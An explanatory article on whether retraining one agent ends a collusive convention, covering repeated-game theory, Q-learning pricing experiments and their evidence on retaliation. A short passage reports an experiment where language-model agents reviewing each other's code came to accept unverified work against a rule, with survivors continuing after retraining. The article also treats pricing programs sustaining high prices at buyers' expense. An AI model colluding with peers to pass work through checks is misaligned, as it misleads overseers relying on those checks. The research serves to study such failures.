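# Why retraining a single agent can fail to end a collusive or harmful convention among agents

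## What does it mean to retrain one agent inside a convention?

Agents that deal with one another repeatedly often settle into a convention, a stable pattern in which each agent's behaviour fits what the others do. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, such as the software that sets prices for an online shop. Some conventions help everybody. If all drivers in a country keep to the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left. Other conventions harm outsiders, as when two sellers' programs both keep prices high and buyers pay more.

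Someone who finds a harmful convention may control only one of the agents in it, and the natural remedy is then to retrain that one. Game theory gives a reason to doubt that this will work. If the agent's old behaviour was the most profitable reply to what the other agents do, and they carry on as before, then retraining it on the same rewards should lead it back to that behaviour. The evidence is divided on how far this holds for real learning agents.

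### Strategies, equilibria and collusion

Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each post a high or low price every morning. If both post high, each earns 10 that day. If both post low, each earns 5. If only one posts low, it takes most of the customers and earns 15, while the other earns 2. On any single day, a station earns more by posting low, whatever the other does (15 rather than 10, or 5 rather than 2).

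But the stations post prices every morning, so they are playing a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game many times and can see what happened before. A strategy (a "policy" in machine learning) is a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history. Examples include "always low" and "start high, then copy whatever the other station posted yesterday", which game theorists call tit-for-tat.

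A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given the strategies of the others. The best response to a station that always posts high is to post low every day. A patient station facing tit-for-tat does better to post high every day and earn 10 each time. Posting low for good would earn 15 once and 5 a day after that, and alternating between high and low would average 8.5. Both kinds of rival start with the same high price but would react differently to a cut, so an observer who sees only high prices cannot tell which kind the station faces.

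A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Two stations that always post the low price are in a Nash equilibrium. Two patient stations that both play tit-for-tat are also in one, and they charge the high price indefinitely. The same game can therefore have one equilibrium that is good for motorists and another that is bad for them, and neither station can gain in either one by changing only its own strategy.

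The philosopher David Lewis, who brought conventions into game theory in 1969, defined them more strictly than the definition above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he required common knowledge of the pattern among its members, and required each member to prefer that the others conform too. Drivers have that preference, but the tit-for-tat stations don't, since each would rather face a rival that never retaliates. The economist Robert Sugden still counts such arrangements as conventions, and his wider usage suits pricing programs, which share no knowledge of each other. Under the definition above, an agent's behavior can also fit what the others do without being a best response, so a pattern can persist because no agent has found the better reply that exists.

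Collusion is a convention that benefits the agents at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses the word in roughly this sense, for undesirable cooperation. Many economists define it more narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) follows the economist Joseph Harrington in reserving the term for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish anybody, yet they sometimes end up charging high prices too. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) treats this "spurious" collusion as one of at least three phenomena that share the name.

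An agent that leaves a convention backed by real punishment loses money until it returns. If the convention is spurious, the agent may earn more by leaving, and further training on the old reward could be enough to fix the problem.

### How a Q-learning agent learns

Much of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, meaning a situation that the agent can tell apart from others, and each column for an action. The number in a cell, written $Q(s,a)$, is the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. Every period the agent takes an action, receives a reward $\pi$, observes the next state $s'$, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

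$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how far new evidence moves the old estimate. The discount factor $\delta$, below 1, controls how much a reward next period counts relative to the same reward now. Calvano and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$. Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the agent earns 0.30, and the best cell in the next state's row holds 6.0. The bracket comes to 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.0, so the cell moves to 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 6.0 = 5.15. Each update changes only one cell, which is why Q-learning is slow.

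The last term in the bracket lets such a simple program account for a rival's reactions. If a price cut today tends to lead to a state with poor profits, the low value of that state reduces the value in the cell for the price cut. The agent doesn't need a concept of a rival or of punishment to learn this.

To fill its table, the agent has to try actions that look bad. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, it picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest value in the current row. With their main setting, $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, the agent chooses at random 37 per cent of the time after 250,000 periods and about 2 per cent of the time after a million. By the end, it almost never explores, and its strategy is to choose the highest-valued price in each row.

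Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover two Q-learners that face each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore check each pair's behavior for stability, and treat the pair as settled once neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row.

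### The pricing market

The market that Calvano and colleagues built has become the standard test bed. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment. The quantity that firm 1 sells follows what economists call logit demand:

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, $a$ is the quality of the products, and the last term in the denominator represents buyers who choose neither product. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more readily buyers switch for a lower price. Firm 1's profit is $(p_1 - c)\,q_1$, where $c$ is the cost of one unit. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt this market with the original values $a = 2$, $c = 1$, $\mu = 0.25$ and $a_0 = 0$.

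If the firms played the game only once, both would charge about 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium. This is the competitive price, and any price above it is supracompetitive. It is well above the unit cost of 1 because the products differ, so a firm keeps some of its buyers even when it charges more than its rival. The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, is about 1.925. By the demand formula, each firm earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. As with the petrol stations, each firm is tempted to undercut the other. If both charge 1.925 and one drops to 1.66, its profit for that period rises to 0.41, while the other's falls to 0.20.

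A table must be finite, so the firms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells per agent. A settled strategy is a list of 225 prices, one for each state.

Settled play uses very little of that list. A pair that charges the same two prices every period visits one state, and a pair that alternates between two combinations visits two. The states that settled play visits are called on path, and the rest are off path. As soon as a retrained agent tries a new price, it moves the pair off path, and its partner chooses the next price from a row it filled in long before, mostly while both agents were still choosing prices at random.

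Researchers report how far a pair has moved from competition in two ways. Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain. If each firm earns $\bar{\pi}$ on average, and would earn $\pi^N$ at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ at the monopoly price, the pair's profit gain is

$$\frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}.$$

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a price index, $(\bar{p} - p^{N})/(p^{M} - p^{N})$, which puts the average price on the same kind of scale. Both measures are 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly, but they disagree in between. With both firms at 1.70, the price index is 0.50 and the profit gain is 0.71. Profit climbs steeply just above the competitive price and is almost flat near the monopoly price, so the firms collect most of the extra profit in the first half of the price rise.

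This matters when comparing studies. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit gain of 0.85, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report an average price index of 0.67. These results are nearly the same even though the second number is lower, because two firms that both charge the price at index 0.67 have a profit gain of about 0.87. The price index is a more direct guide to buyers' harm, since buyers pay the price.

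### Kinds of retraining

"Retraining" can mean at least three interventions, and game theory does not predict the same result for all of them.

Retraining can mean turning learning back on with the same reward, perhaps with fresh exploration. If the agent was already playing a best response to its partner, it has no better strategy to find. If it wasn't, further training might lead it to a profitable deviation from the convention.

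The operator can also retrain the agent on a changed reward or rule, such as a fine for every price above some limit or a ban on such prices. This changes which behaviour is the best response, so the argument that the agent must drift back no longer applies directly. Whether it does drift back depends on whether the new reward outweighs what the agent can still earn from the old pattern, and on how the partner adapts.

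The operator can also replace the agent with a fresh one, which for a Q-learner means starting with a new table. In a variant called rematching, researchers pair agents that were trained with different partners, so the newcomer is experienced but has no history with its new rival. These categories are somewhat less distinct for language-model agents, because much of what an agent learns during a task can be stored in the record of past exchanges that it rereads each time, while the underlying network stays unchanged. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, replaces a language-model agent by wiping that record.

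Whichever of these the operator chooses, the outcome depends a lot on whether the partner is frozen or still learning. A frozen partner has a fixed strategy. It still reacts to prices, since its strategy lists a reply to each of the 225 states, but those replies never change. The retrained agent therefore faces a stable environment, and the proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy applies again. A learning partner keeps updating its strategy, so it may partly adapt to the retrained agent's new behavior, or draw that agent back into the convention.

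Both frozen and learning partners occur in practice. Calvano and colleagues' agents typically need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years even if a period lasted a few minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on handing pricing over to a Q-learning program, concludes that learning live in a real market is impractical at that speed. Firms that use such programs would train them in simulation and then deploy them more or less frozen. With faster learning methods or regular updates by the firm, the partners would be learning again.

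### What would count as success

The least an operator could ask of retraining is that the agent's own behaviour changes and stays changed after its partner has had time to respond. An agent that lowers its price for ten periods and then raises it again does not meet this standard.

A stricter standard is that the group leaves the convention. An agent can change permanently without this happening, for example if it is one of five sellers and the other four do not change their prices.

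Outsiders care about a third standard, which is whether the harm to them falls. Two firms can abandon one pair of high prices for another that is just as high, which ends the old convention but doesn't help buyers. Retraining can also help buyers temporarily without changing either firm for good. If it sets off a price war, buyers benefit until the firms return to high prices.

Cahyono's experiment shows how far the standards can diverge. Pairs of language-model agents checked each other's work on computer code. A rule told them to accept a partner's work only if a complete log supported it, but the message channel was too small to carry one and the reward favoured acceptance, so the pairs came to accept work without one. Cahyono then stopped the reward and replaced one agent in each pair. The newcomers never accepted unverified work, so mutual acceptance ended in every run. By the first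 two standards, this was a complete success. But the agents that stayed still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of their verdicts, depending on the model, so anyone relying on those checks was still getting code that had passed without the required evidence.

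## Why does a lone agent's best response lead back to the convention?

The argument that a retrained agent will drift back to the convention is simplest when its partner is frozen, but even then the argument has several weaknesses.

### A frozen partner becomes part of the environment

Take the pricing market with its 15 prices and 225 states, and let $f(s)$ be the price that the frozen partner charges in state $s$. If the retrained agent charges $p$, it earns the profit $\pi(p, f(s))$, and the next state is the pair of prices $(p, f(s))$. The most that the agent can earn from state $s$ onwards, $V(s)$, therefore satisfies

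$$V(s) = \max_{p}\,\left[\pi(p, f(s)) + \delta\, V(p, f(s))\right].$$

The first term is this period's profit, and the second is the discounted value of the state that the chosen price leads to. Like the demand formula, the partner's whole strategy, including any retaliation, is now one of the fixed rules that turn a price into a profit and a next state. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process. With 225 states, it is small enough for a computer to solve exactly, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculate best responses to trained agents this way.

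If an operator replaces the Q-learner with a more sophisticated program that has the same goal and the same prices to choose from, the new program can't earn more against the frozen partner than the best list of 225 prices would. In *Learning to Charge More*, a mathematical study of when Q-learning firms keep prices high, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) point out that if the partners look back only one period, some strategy that also looks back only one period does as well as any strategy with a longer memory.

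In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that Q-learning finds such a list with probability 1 if the agent never stops exploring, rewards are bounded and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. For each cell, the rates must add up to infinity so the agent can overcome any bad starting estimate, and their squares must add up to a finite number so random noise averages out. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements.

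Actual training runs fall short of this. Calvano and colleagues keep the learning rate fixed at 0.15, so the squares of the learning rates add up to infinity. That does little harm against a frozen partner, since profits in their market contain no noise. The limited exploration matters more. At their main setting, an agent makes about 250,000 random choices in a whole run, and it may stop exploring before it learns what some unusual sequence of prices would earn. It also can't reach some states. If the frozen partner never charges 1.97, for example, the agent won't return to any state in which the partner has just charged 1.97. The agent's estimates for those states stay wrong, but this doesn't reduce its profit as long as the partner stays frozen.

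### Ties, and why strictness matters

If the old pair of strategies was a Nash equilibrium, the agent's old strategy is still optimal in the new decision problem. An agent that learns well will earn as much as before, but it may behave differently, because other strategies may earn just as much. Watkins and Dayan note that the optimal values are unique even where several optimal policies exist.

In repeated games, several strategies often tie as the best response. Against a petrol station that plays tit-for-tat, "always high" and tit-for-tat both earn 10 a day, so a retrained station could learn either. Motorists would see the same high prices in both cases, but the rival could discover the difference by cutting its price, because an always-high station would not retaliate.

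Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, produced this case by training a small language model with reinforcement learning against a fixed rival that copied the model's last price. The model learned to charge about the monopoly price, which is the best response to such a rival. When they then paired the model with a copy of itself and forced one to cut its price, the other did not react. It had learned that undercutting was unprofitable, but its training had never given it a reason to retaliate.

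An equilibrium is strict if every departure from it lowers the departing agent's payoff. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, apply this condition after every possible recent history, including histories that settled play never produces. No other strategy then does equally well after every history, so an agent that fully solves its decision problem must return to its complete old strategy. The old prices will return under a weaker condition, that every strategy that would change the prices actually charged earns less. If even that condition fails, the retrained agent may return or may settle on another strategy that pays equally well, and the theory doesn't predict which.

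### Punishment

In the pricing market, the partner's reaction can make leaving the convention unprofitable. The monopoly price of 1.925 earns each firm 0.3375 per period, and the best one-period undercut, to about 1.66, earns 0.4117. If the partner stayed at 1.925 whatever the retrained agent did, the agent could even move permanently to the competitive price and earn 0.368 per period, still more than the 0.3375 it earned before. Chica and colleagues call high prices that aren't backed by any threat "naive collusion", and prove that they are an equilibrium only if the high price would already be an equilibrium in a single round, which it is not in ordinary price competition.

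Now suppose that the partner charges the monopoly price as long as both firms did so in the previous period, and otherwise charges the competitive price, at which each firm earns 0.2229. After a single undercut, it never returns to the high price. This is a grim trigger strategy. The economist James Friedman analysed trigger strategies of this kind in 1971. Write $\pi^C$ for the profit inside the convention, $\pi^D$ for the profit from the best undercut and $\pi^N$ for the competitive profit. Staying is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$ and undercutting is worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$, so undercutting fails to pay if

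$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^N} = \frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2229} \approx 0.39.$$

The pricing agents' discount factor of 0.95 is far above this threshold. Keeping to the convention is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. Undercutting is worth 0.4117 in the first period and 0.95 × 0.2229/0.05 = 4.24 from then on, for a total of 4.65. Undercutting would therefore raise the agent's profit for one period but reduce its total discounted profit by 31 per cent.

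A partner can pull a retrained agent back to the convention only if it resumes the high price at some point. A frozen grim-trigger partner never does so after a deviation, so the agent's first exploratory price would end the high prices permanently. The agent would do better inside the old convention but could not return to it, and buyers would pay the competitive price for as long as the partner stayed frozen. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim-trigger strategies in their experiments, and they give a similar reason. While both agents are still experimenting, one of them soon departs from any pattern by accident, and a pair that could not restart cooperation would get stuck.

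Shorter punishments can also deter undercutting. Suppose both firms charge the competitive price for only one period after an undercut, then return to 1.925. The undercut gains the firm 0.4117 − 0.3375 = 0.0742, and the punishment costs it 0.95 × (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.109. One period is enough to deter a firm this patient, but not a firm with a discount factor below about 0.65.

The economist Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that punishments can be both short and harsher than competition. In a stick-and-carrot scheme, both firms charge a very low price for a short time (the stick) and then return to the high price (the carrot). Suppose the stick is one period of pricing at unit cost, so both firms earn nothing. An undercut followed by the stick is worth 0.4117 + 0 + 0.95² × 6.75 = 6.50, less than the 6.75 from staying at the high price.

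The firm that undercut accepts its own punishment because, under Abreu's scheme, refusing the punishment restarts it. The firm could earn more during the stick, 0.069, by charging about 1.32. But refusing once and accepting afterwards is worth 0.069 + 0.95² × 6.75 = 6.16, while accepting immediately is worth 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.41. This scheme can support the monopoly price for discount factors down to about 0.22, well below the 0.39 that grim trigger needs.

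*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes the general form, which Abreu called a simple penal code. It has one path for normal play and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a single player departs from the current path, even if that path is already a punishment, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment path. The code is an equilibrium if, at every point on every path, the gain from departing is no larger than the loss from the punishment that follows.

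The Q-learners can't impose a punishment as harsh as the one above, because their lowest price is 1.43 and two firms that both charge it still earn about 0.205 each. Calvano and colleagues describe the pattern their agents learned as closer to Abreu's schemes than to grim trigger, but milder and with a gradual rather than sudden return to high prices.

### Credible threats

A firm could also threaten to sell at cost for ever if a rival undercuts it. If nobody undercuts, the firm never has to carry out the threat, so a Nash equilibrium can depend on it. But a firm that did carry it out would earn nothing from then on, and would do better to relent. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see. Threats that meet this condition are called credible.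 Friedman's threat is credible because a firm can do no better than charge the competitive price when its rival does the same for ever.

When one agent is retrained, the credibility of its partners' threats matters mostly if those partners are still learning. A frozen program charges whatever price its table lists, however much money it loses, so an agent facing it has to take empty threats as seriously as credible ones. If the partner is still learning, each unprofitable round of punishment lowers the value in its table that led it to punish, and it may stop. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, a study of how pretrained pricing agents fare against unfamiliar opponents, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found no evidence of credible threats among the pairs they trained.

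The one-shot deviation principle makes subgame perfection manageable to check, even though there are infinitely many ways to deviate. As Sivachandran and Paleja state it, a set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by deviating for a single period and then going back to its strategy.

The words "after any history" are essential. For example, a petrol station might post the high price every day except the day after its rival changes its price, when it posts the low one. A rival that cuts its price for one day and then returns to the high price earns 15, 2 and 2, a total of 19 over three days instead of 30. Judged by one-day cuts alone, the high price would seem safe. But a rival that cuts and stays low earns 15, then 5, and then 15 every day after that. The one-day test misses this because it checks only departures from the settled path, while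 the rival's mistake is returning to the high price after the cut. A retrained agent that explores for long enough can find such a plan, so a convention that deters every one-day price cut may still fail to lead the agent back.

### The folk theorem

Many different conventions can survive as equilibria in the same market. The folk theorem applies when players are patient enough and can observe what the others did. Under those conditions, if a pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than it could secure for itself while the others did their worst against it, some equilibrium produces those average payoffs.

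A petrol station can always secure 5 a day by posting low, so the two stations can sustain an arrangement that earns them 10 each. They can also sustain one in which both post high on even days and only the first posts low on odd days, which averages 12.5 a day for the first and 6 for the second. The second station would dislike this arrangement, but if it broke it, a price war would leave it with 5.

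The original theorem assumes that players remember everything, which software with a finite table cannot do. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues build on earlier work to show that strategies with limited memory can approximate all of these payoffs, in equilibria that are strict and subgame perfect. These strategies may need a longer memory than the pricing agents' single period. So there are a great many conventions that would pull a retrained agent back. But the theorem doesn't determine which one a group of agents will reach, since it is equally consistent with high prices and with prices close to the competitive level.

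### Exploitation

A convention can also hold an agent in place without punishment. Suppose two fishing companies let software agents set their catches in a lake that a village depends on. If both show restraint, each earns 3 per season. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one shows restraint, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between the petrol stations, but here outsiders want the agents to cooperate, and the harmful convention is for both to overfish.

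If an operator retrains one agent to show restraint while its partner always overfishes, the retrained agent gets the worst payoff in the game. It earns 0 each season, when overfishing would earn it 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, restraint earns a total of 0 and overfishing earns 20. Giving more weight to future seasons does not help, because the partner never starts to show restraint. The partner does not have to react to the agent's restraint to cause this loss. It only has to keep overfishing, which now earns it 5 a season instead of 1, so it has no reason to follow the agent's example. If the agent then resumes learning from its own catch, it will go back to overfishing.

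Suppose instead that the partner plays tit-for-tat, and overfishes only because it copies what the other company did last season. If the agent shows restraint, it earns 0 for one season, and then both companies show restraint and earn 3 per season. That is worth 0.95 × 3/0.05 = 57, against 20 for continued overfishing. Two tit-for-tat players can look like two constant overfishers for years, but one retrained agent can end the convention between tit-for-tat players, and profits from doing so. Luo and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to make a related distinction among cooperative strategies. A partner that always defects can exploit "always cooperate", while the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate.

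### Miscoordination

Sometimes an agent that leaves a convention loses because it no longer matches the others. Suppose ten software agents exchange work in randomly chosen pairs, and an exchange succeeds only if both use the same message format. The old format omits a record that outside auditors need, and the new one includes it. The new format is also better for the agents, since a match is worth 2 in the new format, 1 in the old one, and a mismatch is worth nothing.

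If a share $x$ of the other agents has switched, the new format earns an agent $2x$ on average and the old one earns $1-x$. Switching pays only if $2x > 1-x$, so more than a third of the others must have switched already. Each agent has nine others to deal with, which gives these average payoffs:

| Agents retrained at once | Each earns in the new format | Each would earn by going back |
|---|---|---|
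| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

A single retrained agent earns nothing while the others keep the convention, although every agent would be better off if they all switched. If five of the ten agents are retrained, they earn more by keeping the new behavior than by going back. The other five would also gain by switching, so if they are still learning, the whole group can switch. Retraining four might be enough if the other six are still learning, but not if they are frozen. The four would earn the same either way, but each of the six would earn 0.89 by joining them and 0.56 by keeping the convention.

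The one-third threshold depends on the payoffs. If a match is worth $a$ in the old convention and $b$ in the new one, an agent gains by switching only once more than $a/(a+b)$ of the others have switched. In the example above, the harmful convention was also worse for the agents. Collusion is harder to end because the agents benefit from it. If the old convention were worth 2 and the new one 1, the threshold would be two thirds. With only two agents, the switch can't build up gradually, and an agent that switches alone always loses as long as its partner keeps the old convention.

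### Where the argument can break

The prediction can fail most directly if the settled strategies were never an equilibrium, because a better reply then exists and retraining may find it. Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learners can settle on such strategies. In their model, every firm starts with a Q-table of zeros and chooses prices at random, with higher-valued prices more likely. By luck, all the firms may pick the same high price throughout the exploration phase. The value of that price rises, while the value of undercutting stays at zero because no firm has tried it. Once exploration ends, the firms charge the high price forever.

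The proof's lower bound on the probability of this lock-in is tiny (at most 1 in 50,625 for two firms with 15 prices), because it counts only one of the many paths that could lead there. The proof therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how common it is. The same proof works for the competitive price. A high price that rests on this kind of ignorance is fragile, because the argument requires every firm to rank that price first, and a retrained agent that explores again can discover that undercutting is profitable.

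Existing measurements don't settle whether trained pricing agents are in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found that both agents played best responses on path in about half of their sessions, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible deviation would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

The prediction can also fail if the operator changes the reward. Suppose the agent pays a fine in every period in which it charges more than 1.50, and its partner plays grim trigger. Staying at the monopoly price is now worth 6.75 minus 20 times the fine. The best way to comply is to charge 1.50 in the first period and the competitive price from then on. This earns 0.379 in the first period, while the partner still charges 1.925, and 4.61 in total. Compliance is therefore the best response if the fine is above about 0.107 per period, which is a little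 under a third of the collusive profit. With a smaller fine, the agent still does best by charging the monopoly price, but it earns less than before.

The partner may also adapt, which can help the operator. If the retrained agent stays at the competitive price while its partner stays at 1.925, the partner earns only 0.118 per period and could earn 0.223 by matching the competitive price. A partner that keeps learning should discover this if the agent keeps its price there for long enough. But both firms would then earn 0.223 instead of the 0.3375 they earned before, and if both are still exploring, they may raise their prices again.

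Askenazi-Golan and colleagues study agents that all learn at once. If every agent's table starts close enough to the one that supports a strict subgame perfect equilibrium, and the learning steps are small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agents' preferred actions never change. This applies fairly directly when an operator turns learning back on in an agent already at such an equilibrium, as long as exploration doesn't push the agent's estimates too far from where they started. It does not cover an agent with a fresh table, which starts far from the equilibrium. That agent might rejoin the old convention, draw its partner into a new one, or fail to settle.

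The mathematics doesn't determine which of these cases describes a given pair of trained agents, so researchers have to find out after the agents have settled, by disturbing them or computing best responses to them.

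## What happened when one of two pricing algorithms was forced to cut its price?

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let two pricing agents settle on high prices, then made one of them charge less for a period and watched how the other responded. The results started the debate over whether pricing programs learn to retaliate.

They ran 1,000 sessions of each version of their experiment. In each session, two untrained agents played each other in the 15-price market until their strategies settled. Nearly all sessions settled, though this took more than 1.5 million periods on average in the main version. The average profit gain was 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.11. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a grid of 100 learning rates and 100 rates of exploration, so the high profits did not depend on a lucky choice of settings.

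The pairs reached these profits in different ways. In 28 per cent of sessions both agents charged the same constant price, and in 37 per cent they charged two different constant prices. In another 24 per cent they alternated between two combinations of prices, and in the rest they went through longer cycles.

### The forced price cut, period by period

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the rival would retaliate against a price cut. They took each pair's settled strategies, lowered one agent's price for a single period, and then let both strategies run as before. In the main test, they lowered it to the price that would earn that agent the most in that period against the rival's settled price.

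The most common shared price was 1.78, which roughly fifty pairs settled on. In period 1, one agent charges whatever the experimenters impose. The rival still charges 1.78, because it can only react to the previous period's prices. In period 2, the rival cuts its price by around 13 per cent, to about 1.54, and the cut is almost the same whether the forced price was 1.43 or 1.74. The deviating agent, now back on its own strategy, moves to a price just above its rival's, so it raises its price if the forced cut was large and lowers it further if the cut was small. Both agents then climb back towards 1.78.

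The following averages from Calvano and colleagues are for these pairs:

| Forced price in period 1 | Deviator's price in period 2 | Change in its discounted profit | Share of cuts that lost money | Length of the low-price phase, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% | 5.9 |
| 1.51 | 1.56 | −3% | 98% | 5.7 |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% | 5.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% | 5.6 |
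| 1.74 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% | 5.6 |

Most pairs that started from other prices took between 5 and 7 periods to recover. In the sessions where both agents charged the same price, over 95 per cent of the forced cuts lost money. Across all sessions, including those with unequal prices or cycles, 93.6 per cent of the forced cuts in the main test lost money.

The demand formula shows roughly where the loss comes from. When both agents charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per period. An agent that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.355 in period 1, a gain of about 0.03. In period 2, with both prices near 1.55, it earns about 0.25, a loss of about 0.07. The net loss over the two periods is about 0.04, but the total loss, 3 per cent of the agent's discounted profit, is 0.19. About four-fifths of the loss must therefore come later, while prices are climbing back.

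Calvano and colleagues also held one agent at the competitive price for five consecutive periods, and prices then followed a similar path back. They then checked what happens from each of the 225 states, including those in which both agents have just charged an unusual price. In 92 per cent of sessions, every state led back to the settled prices. The median return took five periods, and few took more than ten. In one session they mapped in detail, both agents' prices first moved towards a similar low level before rising.

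If an operator temporarily lowers one agent's price and then lets the agent resume its old strategy, buyers should therefore expect only a few periods of lower prices.

### Evidence that the agents learned a strategy

Prices can also stay high because agents have learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output, which kept prices up, and did so even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future. Such firms can't be using retaliation. Calvano and colleagues ran similar checks in their own market and found that prices were less collusive under those conditions.

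The researchers first made the agents less patient. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, slightly below the level at which even grim trigger can support the monopoly price, reduced the profit gain from 0.85 to 0.16. That is close to the competitive level, since agents that rounded the competitive price up to the next available one would have a profit gain of about 0.12. Agents with no memory of past prices had a profit gain of only 0.185.

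Among the most impatient agents, those with discount factors below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a lower discount factor also makes agents overwrite old estimates faster and so learn less well. If so, some of the earlier fall in profits might have come from changes in learning rather than from impatience. The results for memoryless agents are better evidence that reactions to past prices matter.

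When the experimenters lowered one agent's price from 1.78 to 1.74, a cut of about 2 per cent, both agents went down to about 1.55 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this also points to punishment, because a system that was simply drifting back to its resting point would not first move much further away from it. They also found that settings which produced harsher reactions tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

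This evidence rules out a gradual return to the settled price, but it doesn't show that the reaction exists to deter price cuts. An agent would also react to a tiny cut with a large one if its table happened to list fairly low prices in most states other than the settled one. Averaged over all sessions, the learned strategies do look roughly like that. The correlation between harsher reactions and higher profits may not show deterrence either, because more exploration could produce both. Replications in 2026 dispute that the rival's price cut is a punishment at all.

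### What the forced cut leaves out

Nobody retrained either agent in this test. The deviating agent went back to its old strategy as soon as the forced cut ended, and neither agent updated its table. The return to high prices therefore shows how the two old strategies interact. A retrained agent might have a different list of 225 prices, so a state that used to lead back to 1.78 could lead to a different price.

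The test shows how a frozen partner reacts to a cut, but not the best an agent could do in response. Like the one-day price cut in the petrol-station example, it covers only a short departure followed by a return to the old behaviour. Most of the deviator's loss builds up during the climb, which is partly determined by the deviator's own old strategy. An agent that had learned to do something else from period 2 onwards might lose less, or even gain.

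Another calculation by Calvano and colleagues bears more directly on retraining. They compared each agent's learned strategy with the best response to its rival's settled strategy. Both agents were playing best responses on path in only about half of the sessions, but on average an agent's strategy earned just 0.2 per cent less than the best response. Many of these losses arose because the ideal price fell between two prices on the coarse grid and the agent had learned the slightly worse one.

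If the 0.2 per cent figure is right, an agent retrained against a frozen partner has almost nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's figure is 17.5 per cent, which would give the agent plenty to gain.

Even on the original figures, some conventions look less secure than others. Both agents played best responses in 67 per cent of sessions with constant prices, but in only 29 per cent of those that alternated between two price combinations and 2.5 per cent of those with longer cycles. Agents almost never had a best response for all 225 states, although their average loss across all states was below 2 per cent.

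### More firms and harder markets

Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with more firms, a longer memory, and a firm that entered and left the market at random. In each case, the forced cut was to the most profitable price for a single period.

| Version | Profit gain | Rival's price cut in the next period | Forced cuts that lost money | Length of the low-price phase, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
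| Two firms | 0.85 | 13% | 94% | 5.7 |
| Three firms | 0.64 | 8% | 88% | 11.7 |
| Four firms | 0.56 | 8% | 90% | 18.4 |
| Two firms that remember two periods | 0.57 | 3% | 44% | 24.0 |
| Two firms, and a third that comes and goes | 0.57–0.58 | under 1% | 43–45% | 9.6–9.8 |

With three or four firms, the rivals' first reaction is milder, but prices take much longer to recover. Profits also fall, partly because each agent's table grows from 3,375 cells to about 50,000 with three firms and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to 0.75 and the low-price phase shortened to 7.5 periods.

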